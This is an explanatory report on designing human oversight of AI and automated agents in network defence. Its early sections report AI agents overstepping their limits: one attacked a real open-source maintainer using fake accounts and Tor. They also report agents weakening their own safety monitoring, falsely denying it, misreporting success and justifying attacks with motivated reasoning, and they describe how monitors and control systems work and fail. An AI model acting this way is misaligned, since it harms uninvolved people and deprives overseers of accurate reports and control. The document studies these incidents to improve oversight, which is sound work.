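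The attack failed because the maintainer refused the code. Under the usual approval rule for open-source code, it would also have been kept out if the maintainer had not responded. The project's approval rule made up for AISI's late supervision. The fake accounts were an attempt to defeat that rule, and they might have worked on a volunteer with dozens of reports to read. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

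### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested what information would have stopped the agent. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically summarises the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. The AISI researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

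The original summary called the maintainers "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainers were not among its authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The agent continued from each version for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet connection.

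Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it did so in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The direct prohibition worked far better than a list of facts from which the agent could have drawn the same conclusion. An operator would normally put such an order in the task instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

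The researchers also paused the task and asked the model about it. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, though its size depended on the wording. Only three clearly showed the gap when asked whether the maintainer was real.

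Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on an uninvolved person, so the maintainer could not be one. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them the longer an attack went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to details of the training.

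A larger experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%. The Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's later models did much better, with rates of 1% or less. They also recognised more often that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Until someone can separate the two, a low rate in a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside one.

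An agent can also have a clean record because it lacked the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in these challenges, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason. A supervisor who saw only the result could not have told whether the model had shown restraint or had been blocked.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to the Reuters report carried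 in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Such behaviour is uncommon but not extremely rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding agent transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from its authors' own use. In the public dataset, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8%. At those rates, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have about 19 cases of the first kind and 18 of the second. Its supervisors could not rely on the agents' closing reports to find them, because some of those reports would themselves be misleading.

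These cases differ from the earlier ones in how the system's limits are set. A Patriot battery can misjudge its target, but a switch determines whether it may fire without an operator's consent. An AI agent gets many of its limits as text and interprets what they cover. In the larger AISI experiment, some models treated a generic message to continue the task as authorisation for an attack. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes an older Claude model that found a real company with a name like its fictional target's. The model assumed it was allowed to attack the company because it could reach it from the test network, and it stopped only when researchers told it plainly that it had no authorisation.

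The other difference is that the agent writes much of the evidence about its own conduct. Patriot's display was wrong about the Tornado, but Patriot did not alter its records when someone questioned the shot. The university analysts who used the Companion had a mild version of this problem and solved it with screenshots, which the model could not make up. Supervisors of more capable agents need evidence that the agent cannot make up for every kind of action.

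### Records that the agent cannot write

Lawyers have begun to list what such a record should contain. Lowenstein's *For the General Counsel*, an alert from an American law firm, advises companies to check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, external contacts, approvals and anything it left behind. AISI's case shows what each is for:

| Record | What a supervisor can establish from it | In the AISI incident |
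|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including later summaries | What the agent had permission to do | The summary called real people "personas" |
| Tools and credentials | What it was able to do | It had open internet access and made its own GitHub accounts |
| External contacts | Whom it reached | Traffic through Tor raised the alarm |
| Approvals | Who allowed an action | The maintainer refused the code |
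| Items left behind | What someone has to undo | Code changes, messages and accounts stayed on GitHub |

The agent should not be able to change these records. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which the agent could disguise but not delete. An investigator who relied only on the GitHub page would have seen the version the agent had edited.

A model's written reasoning is useful but can mislead. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged the run, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Summaries of the reasoning are less reliable still. In the AISI replays, the summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. The researchers think that these refusals came from the separate model that writes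 the summaries. A supervisor reading such a summary could have wrongly believed that the agent had stopped.

It may help to show the evidence to a model that isn't doing the task. Security Affairs reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, separate copies of the same model recognised 79% of the individual clues as signs that the target was real, while the agent had recognised 1% in its own reasoning. But the checker should probably not see the agent's notes. When AISI's researchers told Mythos 5 to investigate the maintainer, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, although most of the other models often got this right.

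### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Monitoring models read an agent's actions and reasoning, then raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model. Once someone has marked the job as stopped, the next request fails. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

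If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, it blocks all requests. This avoids the usual weakness of supervision, where the machine carries on when the supervisor is missing. But a fault in Control Room also stops every job that depends on it, which a research laboratory can accept more easily than a hospital whose defences run on agents.

The 35 seconds start only when someone, or a monitoring model, decides to act. If AISI had owned such a system in July, it would have saved at most an hour of a delay of up to three days. Monitors that speed up detection therefore matter more than the speed of the halt, and OpenAI's agents weakened such monitors. An agent that silenced a monitor without touching Control Room would presumably keep running, because no stop order would arrive.

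OpenAI has also reduced what an agent can do before anyone reacts. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, states that the company's most advanced models now train without live internet access. Without that access, an agent in training cannot pressure a maintainer on GitHub, even if its supervisor is slow to respond.

### Finding and repairing the damage

Stopping an agent does not reverse its earlier actions. In the replays, models that gave up the attack typically did nothing to undo what they had done to the maintainer. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted. This kind of recovery cannot undo someone having read a deceptive message, and it is slower than reconnecting a server because the affected accounts and people are outside the operator's organization.

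AISI found its incident through one unusual data transfer, then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had more trouble finding its incidents. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search overlooked a batch of transcripts from tests that had internet access nobody had noticed, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains.

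Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar severity. At one minute per transcript, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review them, so the check had to rely on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation. That model could share their blind spots, although it did find all four known incidents again.

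These organisations have specialist staff and unusually complete records. Lowenstein warns that others may lack comparable monitoring or any procedure for alerting third parties. Their only safeguard could be a human checkpoint at the end of a task, which would catch only errors that appear in the finished work. A correct answer to AISI's challenge, for example, would not have revealed the fake accounts.

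### Approval for a thousand agents

Requiring a person's approval for every action would have stopped Mythos 5 only if the approver had kept paying attention. It also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, they generate 60,000 requests an hour. At 20 seconds per request, the company would need 333 people reviewing requests without a break. The planted-command tests also suggest that people who see so many requests soon stop refusing the bad ones.

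Narrow permissions could remove the need for a person to review most of these actions. The company could let its agents read approved websites and work on test machines freely, and block everything else unless a person approves it. If one action in 1,000 needs approval, 60 requests arrive an hour, and five reviewers can spend four minutes on each with time to spare. With these limits, Mythos 5 would have needed permission to create its first GitHub account in AISI's test. Deciding whether to allow that is much easier than judging, hours later, whether a long series of commands is an attack.

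For this to work, the limits have to be in the network and the accounts, where the agent cannot reinterpret them. A written prohibition still failed in three of 25 replays. A partial block may fail too, since Mythos 5 used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. It is safer to block every route except those the task needs. AISI now requires a justification for giving a test internet access and is building finer network controls. These restrictions make its tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would have the whole internet.

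Permissions are harder to set for a coding agent because its job is to change software, and the company's monitoring is also software. The company can at least allow only people to change the monitoring. It also has to consider what its agents can do together. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. A rule against creating accounts would not have stopped an agent from using one it had inherited, so the company would also have to close the accounts after each run.

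## The Sol framework: analysts and software agents working jointly

Narrow permissions limit the damage an AI agent can do, but they don't help the agent and its supervisor work out together what is happening on a network. Coactive design is meant to help them do that. Several of the researchers who developed the method also worked on Sol, a network defence framework built at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola.

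### Required and optional support

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines a person or machine as dependent in an activity if it lacks some knowledge, skill, ability or resource that the activity requires. Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage these gaps while working on the same task. Each party has to contribute something. For example, a railway engine pulls a freight car, and the car carries cargo that the engine has no room for.

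Support is required if the job fails without it, and optional if the performer could manage alone but does better with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. In the file server example, the analyst's remark about the finance team's quarterly archive was optional support. The software could have compared the accounts without it, but later and with a greater risk of error. Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling optional support well separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

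Every form of support creates new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, an analyst who lets software trace a suspicious process needs a way to tell the software where to look next, which someone has to build.

Observability, predictability and directability turn these needs into design requirements. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was safe to drive through. When unsure, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, and the operator's answer directed the robot. The operator could also predict that the robot would ask before going on. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the two worked jointly without the robot needing approval.

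The designer provides only as much of all three as the chosen forms of support need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Rating who can perform and who can help

To find those forms of support, designers break the job into subtasks and rate each party twice, once as the performer and once as a supporter of someone else. The ratings use four colours:

| Colour | As the performer | As a supporter |
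|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Help would make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help would make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it but needs help | Help is required |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Here is such a table for the file server, with ratings invented for the example:

| Subtask | Software performs | Analyst supports | Analyst performs | Software supports |
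|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the mass rewriting of files | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Tell an attack from a legitimate job | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| Judge what isolation would disrupt | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Isolate or reconnect the server | Green | Red | Green | Green |
| Check what happens afterwards | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |

Because telling an attack from a legitimate job has yellow ratings, the analyst and the software need a shared screen where they can exchange findings during the investigation. An ordinary approval screen would show her only a finished proposal and two buttons. The shared screen should also show when the software will isolate the server if she does not respond. On the busy night described earlier, she needed eleven minutes to undo a false alarm but had only ten. If the shared screen cut the time she spent tracing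 the process from four minutes to two, she would finish in nine.

The orange ratings need more care. The software can list the machines connected to the server, but it doesn't know that one of them will stop a packing line at 2:10. It needs a person's help to judge the disruption, and at two in the morning that person may be asleep. The designers can ask the warehouse in advance and store the answer, or restrict the software to milder actions until somebody responds. If they do neither, the software will judge the disruption alone, which they have already rated it unable to do.

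A green rating for isolating the server means that the software is able to do it, but doesn't show whether it is allowed to. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish between lacking an ability and being permitted or forbidden to act by a rule.

Some users of the method convert the colours into scores. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) did this for four software agents exploring a simulated maze, counting green as 3 and red as 0 and adding up the results. Their leader agent scored 6 as a performer although it could not do two of its four tasks. A total like this is risky for a security system, because excellent detection doesn't make up for an inability to judge what an outage will cost.

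### How Sol divides an investigation

Bradshaw, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) call Sol's central idea "coactive emergence", meaning that analysts and software agents come to understand a complex situation by working together. Sol's agents, which long predate today's language models, are programs that process network traffic under the analysts' instructions, and the work runs in a repeating cycle.

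Suppose an intruder is copying a company's designs to an outside address in amounts too small to trigger an alarm. An analyst suspects this kind of theft and writes a policy for the agents to find any machine that sends data to an unfamiliar address at about the same hour three nights in a row. The agents tag the matching traffic and list 40 machines on a display they share with the analysts.

The analyst disputes most of the findings, because 38 of the machines are sending files to a backup provider that the company hired last week. She tells the agents to exclude that provider and find out what else the other two machines have contacted. If their next findings change her idea of the attack, she rewrites the policy and the cycle starts again.

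In Sol, an analyst's disagreement with an alarm changes what the agents do next, whereas in ordinary alert triage she closes the ticket and the same rule may raise the same alarm the next day. The joint work also starts with the first suspicion, rather than only once the analyst is stuck, as in A²C. But her correction can be wrong. If the intruder has an account with the same backup provider, she has told the agents to ignore the theft. A sensible version would give such exceptions an expiry date and keep them visible to her colleagues.

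### KAoS policies

Sol governs its agents through KAoS, a system for writing and enforcing policies. An authorisation policy permits or forbids an action, and an obligation policy requires an action or waives the requirement. For the file server, a company might write these:

- **Authorisation:** an agent may block a single account, but it may not isolate a file server unless an analyst has approved.
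- **Obligation:** an agent that tags traffic from the payroll database must notify the analyst on duty.

KAoS enforces these policies outside the agents' code, so an analyst can change what the agents may do without reprogramming them, and the policies still constrain an agent whose reasoning is faulty. By contrast, many of the limits on the AI agents that went out of bounds in 2026 existed only as text.

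A barrier can enforce prohibitions more easily than obligations. It can block an isolation command, but it cannot make an agent notice that traffic is suspicious or report honestly. At best, a separate program can check whether the agent sent the required notification. A policy also covers only the actions its writers thought of. For example, a rule against isolating file servers would not stop an agent from disabling every account that can open the files.

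### Why Sol's designers rejected both loops

Sol's designers reject both "in the loop" and "on the loop" as design goals. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), written by many of the same researchers, gives the clearest account of the reasoning. It argues against the levels of automation, a scale on which approval and veto are neighbouring levels.

One complaint is that the original scheme restricts who may start an exchange. Only the person can request options, and only the computer can report. The person is always the supervisor, with an implied duty to keep watching. The computer has no way to request information about the finance team's archive, and an analyst who already has that information can't provide it before a proposal appears.

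The scale also treats work as a sequence in which one party finishes before the other begins, although a person with a veto has to follow the computer's work as it happens. Johnson and colleagues point out that at one level the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the level includes no function for stopping it.

A higher level of automation also doesn't always mean that the machine has more power. A computer that only gathers options may have more influence than one that selects among them, even though it seems to rank lower, if the person can't see what it left out. Software that filters alerts has this kind of power.

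A single number may also not show what kind of autonomy a machine has. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can do all the work but has a person directing every step is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed, yet a rating of level six might make it look semi-autonomous.

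These objections apply better to a whole investigation than to one drastic action, such as cutting off a file server. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for that kind of action, "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

IHMC's own robots show that coactive design can combine joint work with operator approval. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (Calvert, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-legged robot whose operator chooses a destination, after which the software plans a path and the next few steps. By default the robot waits for the operator to approve each plan. The operator can reject a plan, or adjust the planner's settings and get a new one. An operator who trusts the planner on a given stretch of ground can switch off the review and let the robot walk.

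### The evidence for Sol

Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2012 that Sol's approach could qualitatively improve analysts' awareness of what is happening on a network. A 2015 report on the research acknowledged that Sol had no robust experimental validation. The report described an exercise with ten teams, but the exercise was used to study the teams' strategies, not to test Sol. Sol is therefore a detailed proposal, and nobody knows whether analysts using it would catch more attacks.

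No controlled test of a coactive security tool seems to have appeared since. Tariq and colleagues simulated the analysts in their test of A²C's joint investigations. Banstola and colleagues observed real analysts using the Companion, but without a comparison group. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, has set out a research plan, without test results, for security operations centres in which AI agents learn from their interactions with analysts.

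A fair test could give two groups of analysts the same detection software and the same alerts, including a few planted attacks and a few harmless jobs that resemble attacks. One group would approve or refuse finished proposals, and the other would share the investigation with the software. The researchers would count missed attacks and wrongful isolations, and record how long each group took. Without planted attacks, they could not tell whether the joint group was deciding better or only felt better informed.

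### Results from robotics

The strongest result for coactive design comes from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest to develop robots for disaster response. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. DARPA limited communication to encourage autonomy. IHMC's team used coactive design and accepted the penalty for communicating more.

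IHMC came first of 26 teams with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. The penalty was small. IHMC scored 95 for saving bandwidth, against 99 for the best of the nine leading teams, and only two of the nine did better on time. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so Johnson and colleagues credit the result to recovering from mistakes rather than avoiding them.

The team developed one such recovery method while trying to automate picking up the hose. They first recorded a successful attempt as a script and replayed it. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator see a mistake coming, but any failure still meant starting over. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

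In the contest's five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts and let half of them run without intervening. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm into position, but the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without the rarely used option of moving single joints.

Security teams use similar scripts, called playbooks, which might disable an account, isolate a machine and then wipe it. The robot team's experience is a good reason to let an analyst see the next step and skip the wipe without abandoning the rest of the playbook.

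The contest did not isolate the effect of coactive design, because the teams also differed in skill, software and preparation, and IHMC had put a large effort into a reliable walking algorithm. Nobody tested the same robot and operators with a conventional interface. IHMC came second in the 2015 finals, which used physical robots. That makes luck a less likely explanation for its results, but the other differences could still explain them. Calvert and colleagues add that robots in the challenge depended on footsteps that operators placed or adjusted, which slowed the robots down.

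IHMC still uses the approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes robots whose operators can edit tasks while the robots carry them out. The fastest passage through a door took 14 seconds. In one test, a robot walked up to a pull door and opened it 12 times in a row, though a run that long would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were one in five. The dissertation compares its results with published ones and with earlier IHMC systems, so it is again not a controlled test of the design method.

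The later robots also show how quickly the colour ratings in a table can go out of date. In 2013 the team had the operator recognise the hose because they believed an algorithm "would never be as reliable as the human". The 2026 robots find doors, tables and coloured balls with their own cameras. A security team that rated its software two years ago should expect that some yellow ratings would now be green, and should check this before relying on it.

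The contest result is hard to apply to network defence. IHMC's operator had one robot and up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while an analyst may have 14 alerts an hour. The hose task also involved no deception, whereas an intruder who knows that analysts and agents share a display can create traffic that misdirects both. The lesson about recovery probably applies best, because security software will also make mistakes that its designers did not foresee.

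### A laboratory result against joint work

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. Johnson and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments to show that design choices can affect a team's performance, which is a weaker claim than saying that coactive designs perform better.

In 1999 Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested ten levels of automation with 30 participants in a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but they then recovered less well if the computer failed.

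A defender of coactive design can reply that two lists of options are not much of a partnership, since the participants had more to read but could not ask the computer why it had suggested something or tell it what to leave out. That is reasonable, but it implies that joint work can make matters worse if the designers get the details wrong. An analyst who has to read the software's hypothesis, form her own and then reconcile the two may decide later than one who works alone.

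### Do levels of automation still have a use?

Endsley defended the levels of automation in 2018. She argued that a designer still has to choose how much of each function to automate, and that many experiments have found that this choice affects people's workload and their understanding of the situation. Kaber accepted that the existing scales have weaknesses, but he wanted researchers to develop them into models that could predict performance rather than abandon them.

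The levels-of-automation approach has a better experimental record than coactive design. Researchers can set a level of automation, change it and measure the effect, as Endsley and Kaber did. An interdependence table has no single setting to vary, which may be one reason why controlled tests of coactive design are scarce.

The critics are more convincing about design. A programmer can learn from a level-five rating that the analyst must approve the isolation, but not that the analyst's screen should show the account name and the list of dependent machines. A security team could use the table to build that screen, but it would still need a level, or a plain rule, for what happens when the analyst doesn't answer.

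### Is a machine a teammate?

The developers of coactive design want robots to behave less like tools and more like teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to compare computers to teammates. He argues that computers have different abilities from people and cannot take responsibility, so designers who imitate human teamwork may overlook better designs, such as powerful tools that leave people in control. Like the coactive designers, he rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control.

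*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) summarises a related objection that Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made in 2007. They argued that people expect certain behaviour from a teammate, especially when the stakes are high and events are unpredictable, and that robots could not meet those expectations. They suggested that it is more accurate to call a machine a tool if it lacks the necessary properties. Stefik largely accepts their assessment of the machines of the time but wants to build better ones.

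J.C.R. Licklider, who proposed a partnership of people and computers in 1960, thought the greatest barrier was that computers could not communicate in human language. They now do so fluently. This makes the objection about expectations more pressing, because people tend to trust an agent that writes like a colleague as they would a colleague. That trust can be misplaced, since Mythos 5 could explain that attacking an outsider would be wrong and then carry on with the attack.

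The method doesn't depend on the team metaphor, however. The engine and the freight car are interdependent without being colleagues. A designer who agrees with Shneiderman can still fill in the table, give the analyst a way to correct the software, and call the result a tool. The word does matter when something goes wrong, because calling people and software a "team" can blur who was responsible.

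### What joint work costs

Joint work takes up people's attention. In 2004, Gary Klein and others, including some of coactive design's developers, listed ten challenges for machine team players, the last of which is managing this demand. Johnson and colleagues say they do not address it directly, though they expect their table to direct effort to where it is most useful. It can also save development work. IHMC had nine months to prepare for the virtual contest and saved time by not building software to recognise the hose.

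The analyst time needed to run the framework is the greater problem for a security operations centre. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each of 14 alerts an hour is busy for 56 minutes. Investigating each alert jointly with the software for ten minutes would take 140 minutes, so the centre would need at least three people. She could stay within 56 minutes by investigating two alerts jointly and spending three minutes on each of the other 12. But the centre would then need a way to pick the right two, and an attack that looks routine would be among the 12 that get only a short review.

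### The joint-activity heuristics of 2025

Designers who can't afford a full analysis can check a design against a list. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, in five groups. The right-hand column applies them to the file server:

| Purpose | Heuristics | On the analyst's screen |
|---|---|---|
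| Detecting events | Distinguishable signals; patterns that stand out | A ransomware alarm looks different from a full disk, and a graph shows the jump in rewritten files |
| Making sense of them | Displays as complex as the situation; data in context | Tonight's file activity appears beside that of the last quarter's end |
| Adapting | As little assertiveness as will do; deference to people; adjustable involvement | The software suggests blocking one account first, and the analyst can take over |
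| Shifting perspective | Overview together with details; easy movement between views | She can go from the whole network to one process without losing her place |
| Coordinating | General explanations; explanations of each decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; visible misalignment | She sees what data the software used, whether it is in automatic mode and what it will do next |

The rule on assertiveness includes a scale that runs from showing nothing, through highlighting and recommending, to taking control, as in automatic isolation. Jalaeian and colleagues count any software that filters information or draws inferences as at least moderately assertive, because a misleading suggestion can make people perform worse. On this view, even a tool that only ranks alerts affects the analyst's decisions.

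The last heuristic, visible misalignment, is the most demanding. Software can't reliably detect when its assessment is wrong, so the display has to give people a way to notice. For the file server, the display could show a sample of the rewritten files next to the verdict "probable ransomware". If the files open normally, the analyst has reason to doubt the verdict. This check doesn't depend on the software's reasoning, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing comparable.

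Another of the rules is that people should be able to do the task without fully relying on the automation, so that their involvement stays adjustable. This is hard to follow in a large security operations centre. A centre that receives 3,000 alerts a day bought the automation because its analysts could not review them all without it. It could follow the rule for containment decisions, which are few, but not for the initial review of every alert.

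The heuristics draw on a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried a first version on five designs, and after revisions another 13 each used the heuristics to evaluate two technologies. Their feedback shows whether designers can understand and apply them. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice, and no one has yet shown that analysts make fewer mistakes when their screens follow all 14.

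## Three architectures that combine the designs

Most organisations need more than one oversight design. The company in the file server example might let software watch the server without human involvement, have an analyst and the software investigate an odd process together, and require the analyst's approval before anything cuts the server off. Someone must then decide which design applies to each action. Three published architectures offer different ways to do this. One assigns designs by layer of the system, another by task, and the third by how risky a task is and how far people trust the software.

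### Dividing by layer: Cooperative Infrastructure Defense

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, began researching "digital ants" for network defence in 2006. *Mixed-Initiative Cyber Security* (Haack, Fink and colleagues, 2009) developed the idea into Cooperative Infrastructure Defense, a scheme for organisations whose networks depend on one another. A defensive measure at one organisation can harm its partners. For example, a security update that an internet provider sends straight to its customers could break an old program that one of them relies on. The scheme therefore had to keep people in each organisation responsible for their own network while still working at machine speed.

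It has four levels, which *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (Haack, Fink and colleagues) describes in detail. An enclave is a set of machines that one organisation owns and runs under one policy.

| Level | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A person in charge of one or more enclaves | Sets policy, answers questions and may inspect anything |
| Sergeant | One program per enclave | Turns policy into rules for the machines and shows the supervisor their state |
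| Sentinel | One program per machine, or per group of similar machines | Judges the evidence and works out a solution |
| Sensor | Many small programs that move between machines | Each looks for one sign of trouble |

Information passes up through these levels. Suppose ransomware starts on the file server. A Sensor that counts open files arrives and finds far more than on previous machines. If the server's Sentinel rates this finding as useful, it rewards the Sensor, which then leaves a trail on the neighbouring machines as it moves away, as an ant does after finding food. Other Sensors follow the trail back to the server, where one checks the processor load and another looks for new administrator accounts. The Sentinel combines their findings with the server's history and information from other Sentinels. It refers the case to the supervisor only if the evidence is ambiguous.

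The trails fade so that Sensors do not chase old problems. *Final Report for Bio-Inspired Approaches to Moving-Target Defense Strategies* (Fink and Oehmen, 2012) describes a version in which a trail loses about 9% of its strength every second. A deposit of 20 units shrinks to about one unit in half a minute unless another Sensor renews it. The analyst in the earlier example needed eight minutes before she could decide anything, so nobody could usefully take part at this level.

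Authority passes down from the supervisor to the Sergeant and then to the Sentinels. A supervisor might decide that nothing may cut off the payroll database during working hours. The Sergeant translates this into rules, and the Sentinels apply them. As with the KAoS policies in Sol, people can change what the software does without reprogramming each part. Sergeants can also make agreements with other organisations' Sergeants, which could make their owners legally liable. Haack and colleagues therefore want an explicit limit on the authority a supervisor delegates, such as the largest sum a Sergeant may spend.

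The scheme uses a different oversight design at each level. Humans are out of the loop for the Sensors and on the loop for the Sentinels, which the supervisor can inspect and redirect. The supervisor's control of policy is close to human-in-command. Either side can start an exchange, as the designers of Sol also wanted. Directability is limited, however. Haack and colleagues discourage the supervisor from controlling the lower levels directly because this would interfere with the swarm's ability to adapt.

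Much then depends on the Sentinels' questions, and a Sentinel that is confidently wrong never asks one. The rejector in A²C has the same weakness. Haack and colleagues don't specify what a Sentinel does with the file server while it waits for an answer. There could also be too many questions. If a company installs a new backup program on 20,000 machines and 1% of the Sentinels find the result ambiguous, the supervisor receives 200 questions. At four minutes each, they would take her more than 13 hours. Sentinels share information, so one answer might settle many of the questions, but this would need testing.

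Fink and Oehmen say that this arrangement puts humans "in the right loop", rather than "down in the weeds" with individual items of data. They accept that it gives up a central overview of the whole problem, but argue that modern networks are too fast and carry too much data for anyone to maintain one. The supervisor still gets a summary. A prototype display showed each machine as a coloured square, with more red for file activity, green for memory and blue for processor activity. During the ransomware attack, the file server's grey square would presumably turn redder. It would do the same during the finance team's quarterly archive, so the supervisor would need a way to see the evidence behind the colour.

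### What PNNL's tests measured

The tests mostly measured how quickly the swarm finds threats and how much processor time it uses. Haack and colleagues compared an early prototype with a conventional arrangement of one fixed detector per computer. With three Sensors of each type for every four computers, the swarm detected a threat about as fast and used 11% less processor time. Following trails cut detection time by 34% compared with wandering at random. A separate experiment in *Using Swarming Agents for Scalable Security in Large Network Environments* (Crouse, White and colleagues, 2011) found that dividing a large network into smaller enclaves spread the Sensors more evenly and shortened response times.

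PNNL's *DigitalAnts™* page reports a test on 64 virtual Linux machines in which the swarm quickly identified previously unknown malware derived from a real worm's code. The page lists the project at technology readiness level one, the lowest on the scale US agencies use for new technology.

By 2012 the software could run on simulated networks of up to 20,000 machines. Fink and Oehmen describe a test in which the Sensors searched for a file by carrying fragments characteristic of it. In one run the Sensors matched all 97 fragments within 35 seconds. When the researchers encoded the fragments in a completely different way, to imitate malware that had changed its form, the Sensors still matched nearly half. The researchers used ordinary Windows programs because the computer cluster's rules did not allow real malware. The experiment is good evidence that a swarm can search a large network quickly,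 but much weaker evidence that it can stop an intruder who is trying to avoid it.

An intruder could also have attacked the swarm itself. In the 2011 test version, Sensors were single network messages that Sentinels accepted without authentication, so a forged message could have sent other Sensors to the wrong machine. The team left protection against such forgeries for later.

None of these tests examined how well a person could supervise the system. In 2011 the supervisor's display was only a research prototype, the latest test version had no display, and the team was still planning usability studies. Yet Haack and colleagues concluded that their experiments had "greatly enhanced the security" of critical infrastructure, a claim that goes far beyond their measurements of detection time on test networks. PNNL kept the human supervisor at the head of the hierarchy in later versions, such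 as the one in *Defense on the Move*, a 2014 article, but putting that supervisor in the right loop remains a design intention.

### Dividing by task: Malatji's framework

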